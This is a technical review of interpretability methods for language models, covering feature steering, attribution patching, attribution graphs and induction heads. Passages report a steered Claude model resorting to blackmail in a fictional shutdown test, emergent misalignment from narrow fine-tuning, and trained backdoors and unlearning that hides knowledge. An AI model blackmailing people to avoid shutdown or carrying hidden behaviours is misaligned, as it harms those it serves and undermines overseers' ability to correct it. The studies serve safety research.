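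In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial chat models. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers clamped this feature to ten times its maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a steered version. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this chatbot mentioned the bridge in its response to any question.

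Another feature from the same study was active on mistakes in computer code. Clamping it to a high value made the model predict an error message for code that had no error. Clamping it to a large negative value made the model continue faulty code as if it were correct. The second result is better evidence about ordinary runs, because the feature is active on faulty code without any steering. But an SAE feature's activation is never below zero, so the negative clamp did more than remove the feature.

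### Producing a behaviour and having produced it

The bridge experiment shows that amplifying the feature's direction can make the model talk about the bridge, but it does not explain what the model says when the feature is inactive, as it nearly always is.

Suppose a model gives a certain answer whenever 3a + b is at least 6, where a and b are the activations of two features. In an ordinary run, a is 0 and b is 6, so the model gives the answer. On another prompt both are 0, but when we clamp a to 2, the model gives the answer again. This shows that the first feature can produce the answer, but the second feature produced it in the ordinary run.

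This mistake is easier to make when the feature is active in the ordinary run. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a preliminary experiment in which they asked a Claude model for the colour of grass. Several transcoder features for "green" were active, and two of them looked almost the same, since both were most active on code about the colour green and both raised the logits of words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature feeds into later features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as 00FF00. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited this feature, the answer changed from green's code to blue's. The second feature was therefore active on the grass question and could affect an answer about green, but it did not produce the answer "Green".

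Goel and colleagues also steered Claude Haiku 4.5 in a fictional test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Without steering, the model generally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one made it resort to blackmail when amplified. Goel and colleagues take this to suggest that the feature is "actually causal in desperation-motivated behavior". The experiment shows that amplifying the feature can cause blackmail in this test, but it includes no blackmail without steering that the feature could explain. If another model blackmailed someone without steering, we would have to check separately whether this feature contributed.

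### Persona features in emergent misalignment

A model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines what causes it, and reports that it also happens with incorrect data in many other domains, during reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and in models without safety training.

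To find out why fine-tuning had made GPT-4o misaligned, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activations had increased most and steered the model with each one. Several represented misaligned personas, and one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, had a particularly strong effect. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and steering against it made fine-tuned models behave better. The feature's activation also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before tests of the models' answers revealed any misalignment.

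Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found much the same in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to their original rate of misaligned answers. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

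This is much stronger evidence than the bridge experiment, because the features became more active in unsteered models that misbehaved. However, steering against a feature pushes the model away from villainous text, which might reduce misalignment whatever its cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. A more direct test would set the feature's activation back to what it was on the same prompts before fine-tuning. If harmful answers then became rarer, the increase in the feature's activation would have contributed to them.

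Selection is another problem. A researcher who tries 1,000 features and reports those with the largest effects will find some large effects, and may not know how large an effect a random direction would have had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a design that addresses both problems. The paper extracts a set of persona directions before fine-tuning any misaligned model, so the directions could not simply describe the result. It then compares their effects with those of random sets of the same size. The paper argues that this control is mandatory because of superposition. If concepts overlap, changing almost any direction will disturb several of them.

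### How well features and neurons steer

*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compares SAE features with other ways of steering Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. The model receives an instruction and has to follow it while bringing in a given concept. A second language model scores the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The total is the harmonic mean:

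score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the total is 0. An answer that scores 2 for the concept but 1 on each of the other two measures gets a total of 1.2, so strong steering that damages the text adds little to the total.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, with an average score of 0.894, followed by fine-tuning. Difference in means scored 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. SAE features also did poorly at detecting whether a text contains a concept, with an AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.942 for difference in means.

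The comparison is better evidence about how useful feature steering is than about how well features explain the model, since a prompt can steer a model very well without revealing its internal workings. But the low steering scores are evidence against the common assumption that a feature's label describes what the feature does to the output. The benchmark chose each feature by its label, and if that assumption were right, amplifying a feature labelled "baseball" should produce text about baseball.

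Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, confirmed that poor feature selection was much of the problem. They scored each feature on how well its label matched the inputs that activate it and, separately, on how strongly it affected the output. Few features did well on both. Dropping features with little effect on the output made steering scores two to three times higher and made SAEs competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAE features can even beat simple baselines. It uses AxBench's ratings on two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it, with concepts from several Stack Exchange forums. AxBench's low scores therefore reflect both how researchers chose the features and what features can do.

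Researchers can also steer with neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the output. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

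Detection depends on a neuron's gate and up vectors. Steering with its output vector bypasses both, so it would work equally well if another component normally wrote along that direction. A neuron that does well on both tests is a good candidate for an explanation, but neither test shows that the neuron affected any particular answer the model gave without steering.

Shone and Dunlap come closer to ordinary behaviour by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They studied models with deliberately trained backdoors, emergent misalignment, and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from apparently unrelated data. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods in the study, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, appear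 to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### One direction with several effects

Steering a model more strongly in the same direction can produce a different concept rather than more of the same one, contrary to what most interpretations of steering assume. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed counterexamples in common language models. Using gradient descent, Hewitt found a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards a different task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third.

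If this can happen, the effect of a feature at ten times its maximum activation may be a poor guide to its effect at normal strength. One could object that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, since an optimiser searched for exactly this behaviour. Hewitt replies that SAE directions and differences in means are no more natural, and invites anyone who disagrees to define naturalness precisely. The objection still has some merit, because the model itself adds a neuron's output vector during ordinary runs. The experiment proves that such directions exist, but not how often researchers encounter them. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, and researchers can check this directly by steering at several strengths, including normal ones.

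### The subspace illusion

Even a moderate change can affect the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how this happens in a form of activation patching that copies an activation's value along one direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Researchers often find that direction by optimising for the largest effect on the output.

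Suppose a component has two activations, h₁ and h₂. On "The Eiffel Tower is in", h₁ is 1, and on "The Colosseum is in" it is −1, but no later part of the model reads it. Later parts do read h₂, but it is 0 on every prompt. The information that the model actually uses comes from elsewhere, as a number r that is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum. The model answers "Paris" if the output

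y = r + 2h₂

is positive and "Rome" if it is negative. We now run the Colosseum prompt and copy in different parts of the component's activations from the Eiffel Tower run.

| What we copy | Resulting (h₁, h₂) | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| h₁ only | (1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| h₂ only | (−1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| Both | (1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| The value along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | Paris |

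For the last row, the two runs differ by (2, 0). Projecting this onto the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives (1, 1), and adding that to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The difference in h₁, which the model ignores, causes the patch to change h₂, which is normally constant. The patch completely reverses the answer, although the component has no effect on the answer in ordinary runs.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. Patching the direction changed which name the model gave the higher probability, but patching the whole layer had little effect. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, most of the effect disappeared.

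Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this technical definition, so the test could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves consider sound. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argue that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

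A variation on the example shows how a definition in these terms could go wrong. Let h₁ and h₂ both equal r, and let the model read only h₂. It is natural to say that the component stores r along (1, 1), and patching that direction has the right effect for the right reason. But we can also write (1, 1) as (2, 0) minus (1, −1). The model ignores changes along (2, 0), and the activations never vary along (1, −1). If an illusion is any direction we can split into an ignored part and a normally constant part, this perfectly good explanation is one too. (Splitting it into (1, 0) and (0, 1) avoids the problem, since h₂ does vary.)

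The reply weakens the case for using this definition to separate real directions from illusory ones, but the last row of the table is still not a correct account of how the model chooses "Rome". Copying both activations has no effect, and the patch in that row creates a state, (0, 1), that no prompt produces. These two facts show that the patch is misleading, and researchers can check both without settling the definition.

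### From steering to explaining an ordinary run

Suppose a fine-tuned model has given a harmful answer, and we already know that amplifying a persona feature makes the original model give such answers. Several further experiments would help to establish that the feature contributed to this one:

1. Record the feature's activation during the unsteered answer and compare it with the original model's on the same text. A feature that was no more active than before cannot explain the change through its own activation.
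2. Rerun the prompt with the feature set to its earlier value, and see whether the harmful answer becomes less likely. Because of self-repair, a negative result doesn't settle the matter.
3. Raise the feature in the original model only as far as fine-tuning raised it. An effect that appears only at ten times that level is about steering, not about the answer.
4. Repeat these changes with random directions and with other features, using vectors of the same length, and check whether the model's fluency and other abilities suffer as much.
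5. Trace which later components respond, and check that they also respond in the unsteered run. This guards against routes that are normally inactive.

The second experiment tests the activation claim most directly. The others help show that the effect is specific to the feature and arises through the model's normal computation. To extend the claim beyond one answer, researchers need to repeat the experiments on prompts they did not use to select the feature.

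Tracing later components can also help researchers decide which features to test. Goel and colleagues estimated how strongly features influence later ones, weighting each connection by how the two features are active together in ordinary text. They assembled ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer on a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one, and its rankings were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5. Given only the passages that most activated each feature, it scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes improved the score to 0.446, while adding instead the later features that each one feeds into improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information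 the score was 0.355, so researchers would still have to run the experiment to find out which feature mattered.

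## Calculating each component's contribution to an output

Testing a component by intervention requires another run of the model, and a large model has far too many components to test one at a time. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count about 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, reads a 1,024-token prompt. Several methods therefore calculate an attribution score for every component from only a few runs.

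### Direct logit attribution

The simplest method relies on the fact that each logit is a sum. Let c be the vector that a component added to the residual stream at the last position, U the unembedding vector of a token, and S the number by which the model divides the final vector before the unembedding. Then

direct contribution = (c · U) / S

Suppose S is 2, and the dot products with the vector for "Mary" are 6 for a head, −2 for a neuron and 4 for everything else. Dividing each by S gives contributions of 3, −1 and 2, which add up to a logit of 4.

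As before, the split is exact only if S is fixed. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that methods that split a logit generally need such simplifications.

Direct logit attribution also omits a component's effects through later components. In the indirect object task, it assigns large contributions to the name movers but almost none to the S-inhibition heads, which influence where the name movers attend. It can also overstate a head's importance when there is self-repair, because it counts the head's whole direct effect even if later components would compensate for its removal.

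### Attribution patching

We can include indirect effects by using gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes, including effects that pass through later components. One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the model. It works back from the output and takes about as much compute as two ordinary runs.

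Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a method of that name, which uses these gradients to estimate what activation patching would find. Let a be an activation in the run we want to change, a′ its value on the other prompt, and M the output measure, such as a logit difference:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

If a is 1, a′ is 1.5 and the logit difference rises by 4 for each unit of a, the estimate is 2. Scoring every component takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation about 30,000-fold when scoring every head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt.

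The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, which is more plausible for small changes than large ones. On the indirect object task, it was accurate for the outputs of individual heads but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block.

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching can miss an important component because of saturation or cancellation. Saturation occurs when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position. A small change to its query then makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change might move its attention elsewhere. Cancellation occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4, the total is 1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by a quarter gives a total of 0. To reduce these errors, they recalculate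 the attention weights exactly before using gradients, and repeat the backward pass with one layer's effects blocked at a time.

Researchers then check the highest scores by actually patching those components. This reveals scores that were too high, but researchers may never test a component whose score is wrongly near zero.

Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, according to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, and not from the nonlinear step at the patched component itself. When they corrected the estimates using only a neuron's own activation function, the errors exceeded 750%, which was worse than no correction. They instead add a term for how the gradient changes as the activation moves through the full network. For a single activation, with δ = a′ − a, the corrected estimate is

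δ × M′(a) + ½ δ² × M″(a)

where M′ is the gradient and M″ is the rate at which the gradient changes. If M is a² and we move a from 1 to 3, the plain estimate is 2 × 2 = 4 and the correction is ½ × 4 × 2 = 4. Their sum is 8, the true change. The size of the correction relative to the plain estimate, here 1, also serves as a warning, because a ratio near 1 means that the plain estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version that takes the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

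### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient over the whole way from a baseline to the actual value. They designed the method for a network's inputs, but it works for activations too. For activation i, with actual values a and baseline values b,

IGᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂aᵢ at b + t(a − b) dt

The integral is the average gradient as t goes from 0 to 1. Researchers approximate it by averaging the gradient at perhaps ten points.

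A slightly simplified version of their example shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose the output is min(h, 1), the activation h is 2 and the baseline is 0. The output rises with h until h reaches 1 and then stays flat.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Actually replacing h with 0 | min(2, 1) − min(0, 1) | 1 |
| Gradient at the actual value | (2 − 0) × 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the baseline | (2 − 0) × 1 | 2 |
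| Integrated gradients | (2 − 0) × ½ | 1 |

Attribution patching gives 0 or 2 depending on which run supplies the gradient. The extra term from Zhang and Wang would not help, because the output is linear at both ends and bends only in between. Integrated gradients gives the right answer because it averages the gradient along the path between the two runs, which is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half.

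If we move only one activation, integrated gradients matches the true effect of replacing it, apart from the error of averaging gradients over a few points. But this takes at least as much computation as patching, so to save work we have to move many activations together, such as a whole layer's. The scores then add up to the effect of replacing all of them, a property called completeness, but there is more than one way to divide that total among the activations.

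For example, let the output be min(h₁, h₂), with h₁ = 1, h₂ = 3 and both baselines 0. Integrated gradients gives h₁ a score of 1 and h₂ a score of 0, because h₁ is smaller all along the path. Switching the activations on one after the other and averaging over both orders gives each a score of ½. Resetting either one alone to 0 lowers the output by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of the first two divisions is "somewhat subjective". They and others have proved that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying certain sets of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

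### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the form of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ρ

The coefficient ρ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides an output among the parts of a network layer by layer. We replace each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input, then take the gradient of this simplified model. We treat attention weights and rescaling factors as constants. The Swish function multiplies its input z by a factor between 0 and 1, which we also treat as a constant. Where the model multiplies two varying numbers, as in a gated neuron, each gets half the credit. If the numbers are 3 and 4, multiplying each by its gradient would give each a score of 12, for a total of twice their product, so we halve each score to 6.

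RelP therefore approximates the effect of a change by holding the model's current attention weights and other factors fixed. At z = 2, Swish gives 1.76, which is z multiplied by a factor of 0.88. With a baseline of 0, RelP's estimate of 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 is exact, while the gradient's estimate is 2.18. With a baseline of 1, the true difference is 1.03, and the gradient's estimate of 1.09 is closer than RelP's 0.88.

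RelP scores can also depend on how a network carries out a calculation. If the network computes min(h, 1) by multiplying h by a factor, which is ½ at h = 2, RelP gives the correct score of 1. If the network instead computes this function as 1 − ReLU(1 − h), the ReLU is off at h = 2 and the score is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this dependence a defect of relevance propagation. It is a defect if the score is meant to estimate the effect of replacing h, because that effect is the same in both cases.

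In real models, RelP often approximates activation patching much better than gradient-based attribution patching does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching, with about the same amount of computation. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Arora and colleagues used RelP to find their circuits of neurons.

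### What the baseline decides

A neuron that always adds 6 to the "rain" logit gets a score of 6 from direct logit attribution, but 0 from attribution patching between any two prompts. Both scores are correct, because the first measures how much the neuron adds to the logit and the second measures how much it contributes to the difference between prompts.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify baselines by noting that when people blame a cause, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For an image classifier, they suggest a black image as the baseline. It is less obvious what counts as absence inside a language model. Zero is a natural choice for a sparse feature, which is inactive most of the time, but our constant neuron is never at zero. Taking the baseline from another prompt gives realistic values, but someone has to find a suitable prompt. Arora and colleagues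 use zero when they have no matching prompt for a behaviour, which they expect to be common outside artificial test sets.

### Attribution graphs

The scores so far measure how much a component contributed to an output, but don't show the steps by which it did so. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for drawing these steps as a graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models.

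The graphs use transcoder features because MLP blocks are hard to trace through. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that an SAE feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. A transcoder replaces all those steps with a single one per feature. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks, and put its features in place of the neurons. The result is the replacement model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it has 30 million features.
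2. Run the original model on one prompt, and fix the replacement model's attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values from that run.
3. At each layer and position, add an error node, which supplies whatever the transcoder's reconstruction got wrong. This local replacement model now gives exactly the original's output on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error node contributes to each later feature and to the output logits.
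5. Prune the graph by removing nodes and connections with little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
7. Change the activations of these groups in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

The fourth step is simple because everything between two features is now linear. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ × w

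where aₛ is the activation of s, and w adds up all the routes from s to t along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. With invented numbers, a Texas feature with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to a "say Austin" feature. If another feature and an error node contribute 1 each, the total is 4, and this total determines how active "say Austin" is.

For pruning, the researchers ignore the signs and turn the contributions into shares, here ½, ¼ and ¼. If "say Austin" accounts for 0.8 of the input to the "Austin" logit, the Texas feature's influence by this route is ½ × 0.8 = 0.4. They add up each node's influence across all routes and keep the most influential nodes. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes but reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%.

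Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *Circuit-Tracer*, a library for finding such feature circuits. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

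They then inhibited each group in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers used a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, to find features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

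However, the experiments don't quite test what would have happened without the Texas features. The researchers inhibited features by setting them to negative multiples of their original activations, because setting them to zero often isn't enough to change the answer. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They also changed whole groups of features at once, so the results don't show that any single Texas feature made a difference.

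### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even in those cases they believe they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Many of the failures involve attention. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended there because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before. An induction head explains this, so the older kind of explanation is better on such prompts. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph also leaves out how the model identified the right option.

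In another case, error nodes prevented Ameisen and colleagues from tracing why the model refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, because almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs also omit inactive features, although an output can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, familiar names suppress Claude's "can't answer" features, and Claude may make up an answer because these features were suppressed when they should have been active.

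Because the graphs measure contributions relative to zero, they also include much that is irrelevant to the question being studied. On an addition problem, for example, many features represent only that the text is about numbers. The model needs these features, but they don't explain why it gives a particular number.

### Whether a graph describes the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model might reach the same answer differently. The error nodes guarantee that the two models' outputs match exactly, so the match isn't evidence that they work the same way. Suppose a model calculates x² and its replacement calculates 2x. At x = 3, the model gives 9 and the replacement gives 6, so we add a fixed error of 3 to the replacement to make them match. At x = 4, the model gives 16, but the replacement gives 11 with the same error added.

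Ameisen and colleagues give an example of how a transcoder's graph might differ from the original model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated steps into a few early features. If the original model has such a chain, the cross-layer transcoder's simpler graph misrepresents it.

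The researchers accept the objection in principle, but reply that they trained the transcoder on varied text and made it match every layer rather than just the final output, which should make different mechanisms less likely. They still treat each graph as a set of hypotheses to test in the original model. On 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first had on the second. Multi-step influence on the output also predicted the effects of ablation better than direct connections to the logits did, further evidence that direct attribution leaves out something important.

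When Lindsey and colleagues made the same change to both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They also froze the original model's attention patterns in these tests, so they could not detect effects that depend on attention changing. Some of the predicted effects on other features follow automatically from how they apply the change. For these reasons, they rely most on changes in the model's actual answers. These changes are reasonable evidence for the links they tested, such as the one from Texas to Austin, but give much less support to a long chain of steps that nobody has tested.

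### From one prompt to many

All these scores support activation claims about one input. Direct attribution uses the vectors that components added on that input, gradient methods use gradients at that input's activations, and an attribution graph keeps the attention patterns fixed as they were on that input. The same component may therefore get a different score on another prompt, even though its weights haven't changed.

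Averaging over prompts helps, but a component that contributes 3 on half of them and −3 on the rest averages 0. Kramár and colleagues therefore average the absolute values of the scores. The average also may not hold for other kinds of text. Nanda points out that the heads in the indirect object circuit could be doing something completely different there.

A feature that contributes to an output on one prompt can be difficult to find on another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. An explanation that relies on a "say 'during'" feature for one prompt may therefore not apply to another.

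To support a claim about what a component does using these scores, researchers have to cover a whole range of inputs and confirm the result by intervention. Covering the range is feasible for simple arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues recorded features on all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, and examined the weights connecting those features. The connections formed a more general version of the graph they had found for 36 + 59. They also used the recordings to correct some of their feature labels. They had concluded from ordinary text that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it was active when the numbers being added ended in 6 and 9.

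## Evidence from the weights

A model's weights are the same on every input, so they are the most direct evidence for a claim about what a component does, and researchers can examine them without choosing a prompt. But the numbers in a weight matrix are unlabelled, so researchers usually interpret the matrix by multiplying it by others until the rows and columns of the product correspond to something they can name, such as tokens.

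### What a head would attend to and copy

Elhage and colleagues did this for small transformers without MLP blocks. Let E be the matrix of lookup vectors, one column per token, and U the unembedding matrix, one row per token. Let Q, K, V and O be a head's query, key, value and output matrices. Leaving aside position and rescaling, two products describe a head in the first layer:

attention table = Eᵀ Qᵀ K E

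copying table = U O V E

Both tables have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the attention table is the head's attention score for an earlier token (the column) given the current token (the row). An entry in the copying table is how much the head raises one token's logit when it attends only to another token.

Researchers can use the tables to predict a model's mistakes. Suppose a head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". The current token, "in" or "at", affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep". Whenever the head attends to "keep", the copying table raises both "mind" and "bay", so the head must also raise the wrong completions, "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs in the weights of one-layer models.

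With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also uses eigenvalues as a summary. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue in the copying table means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

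Positive eigenvalues show only that a head copies on average. The following table, with invented numbers, has eigenvalues of 1 and 3.

| | Head attends to "rain" | Head attends to "snow" |
|---|---|---|
| Change in "rain" logit | −1 | −4 |
| Change in "snow" logit | 2 | 5 |

This head copies "snow" but lowers the logit of "rain" when it attends to "rain". Elhage and colleagues note that such cases are possible, and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not proof. They also warn that a head may have a weight of zero for some pair of tokens only because another head already produces the needed effect.

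### Induction heads

In later layers, a head's input also includes what earlier heads have added, so its tables have further terms. Induction heads are the best-known example. In "Katarina Novak … Katarina", an induction head finds "Novak" because a previous-token head has marked it as following "Katarina". If Oₚ and Vₚ are the previous-token head's matrices, the relevant term in the induction head's attention table is

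Eᵀ Qᵀ K Oₚ Vₚ E

The columns now stand for the token *before* the position the head might attend to. For the mechanism to work, this table must match each token with itself, and the induction head's copying table must copy. In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables for every induction head. They had selected these heads for their strong weight connections to the previous-token head, but this did not guarantee the result, because a strong connection could equally have been negative.

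Analysing weights is much harder in large models with MLP blocks, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour. Given a repeated sequence of random tokens, they must find and copy the next token. This test is demanding because ordinary word statistics don't help predict random tokens, but it requires running the model.

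Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Their evidence came from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of heads. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The ablations were suggestive for small models with MLP blocks, and the researchers did not ablate heads in their largest models.

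The evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning in large models is mainly about timing. Over 75% of a model's final in-context learning appeared during a short period of training in which its induction heads also formed. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which lets even a one-layer model form induction heads. One-layer models then developed in-context learning that they otherwise lacked. This shows that induction heads are enough to produce the improvement, but a large model might have other mechanisms.

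Some induction heads do more than copy, so the label can be correct and still leave out much of what a head does. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the random-token test also attended from a sentence to the matching words of its translation. Another helped with a made-up task of labelling phrases such as "grey pear" by their type (colour and fruit), and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right type.

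### Whether induction heads drive in-context learning

In-context learning also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should answer "small". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output seems to carry a summary of the task. To find the function vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts for one task, then inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

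In a study of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, seven models had no head that ranked in the top 2% both as an induction head and as a function vector head. Scores for the two roles were still correlated, since function vector heads typically scored higher on the induction test than 90% to 95% of all heads.

This correlation had confounded earlier ablation studies. Removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples. But in models with more than a billion parameters, when Yin and Steinhardt spared those that were also top function vector heads, removing the rest did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function vector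 heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

Induction heads help models predict later text better than earlier text, but in the larger models they matter little for learning a task from examples. An attention pattern on ordinary prompts may not be enough to distinguish induction heads from function vector heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads in GPT-J that attend to the answers in a list of examples, as an induction head might, but do not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. The two kinds may also be related by training, since Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads started out as induction heads, while the reverse never happened.

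### Reading a neuron through the vocabulary

Researchers can describe a neuron's weights with tokens. The unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron's output vector promotes, and the lookup vectors show which tokens would excite its gate, at least in the first layer. These readings require no prompts and cover every neuron. Shone and Dunlap's steering experiments relied partly on output vectors.

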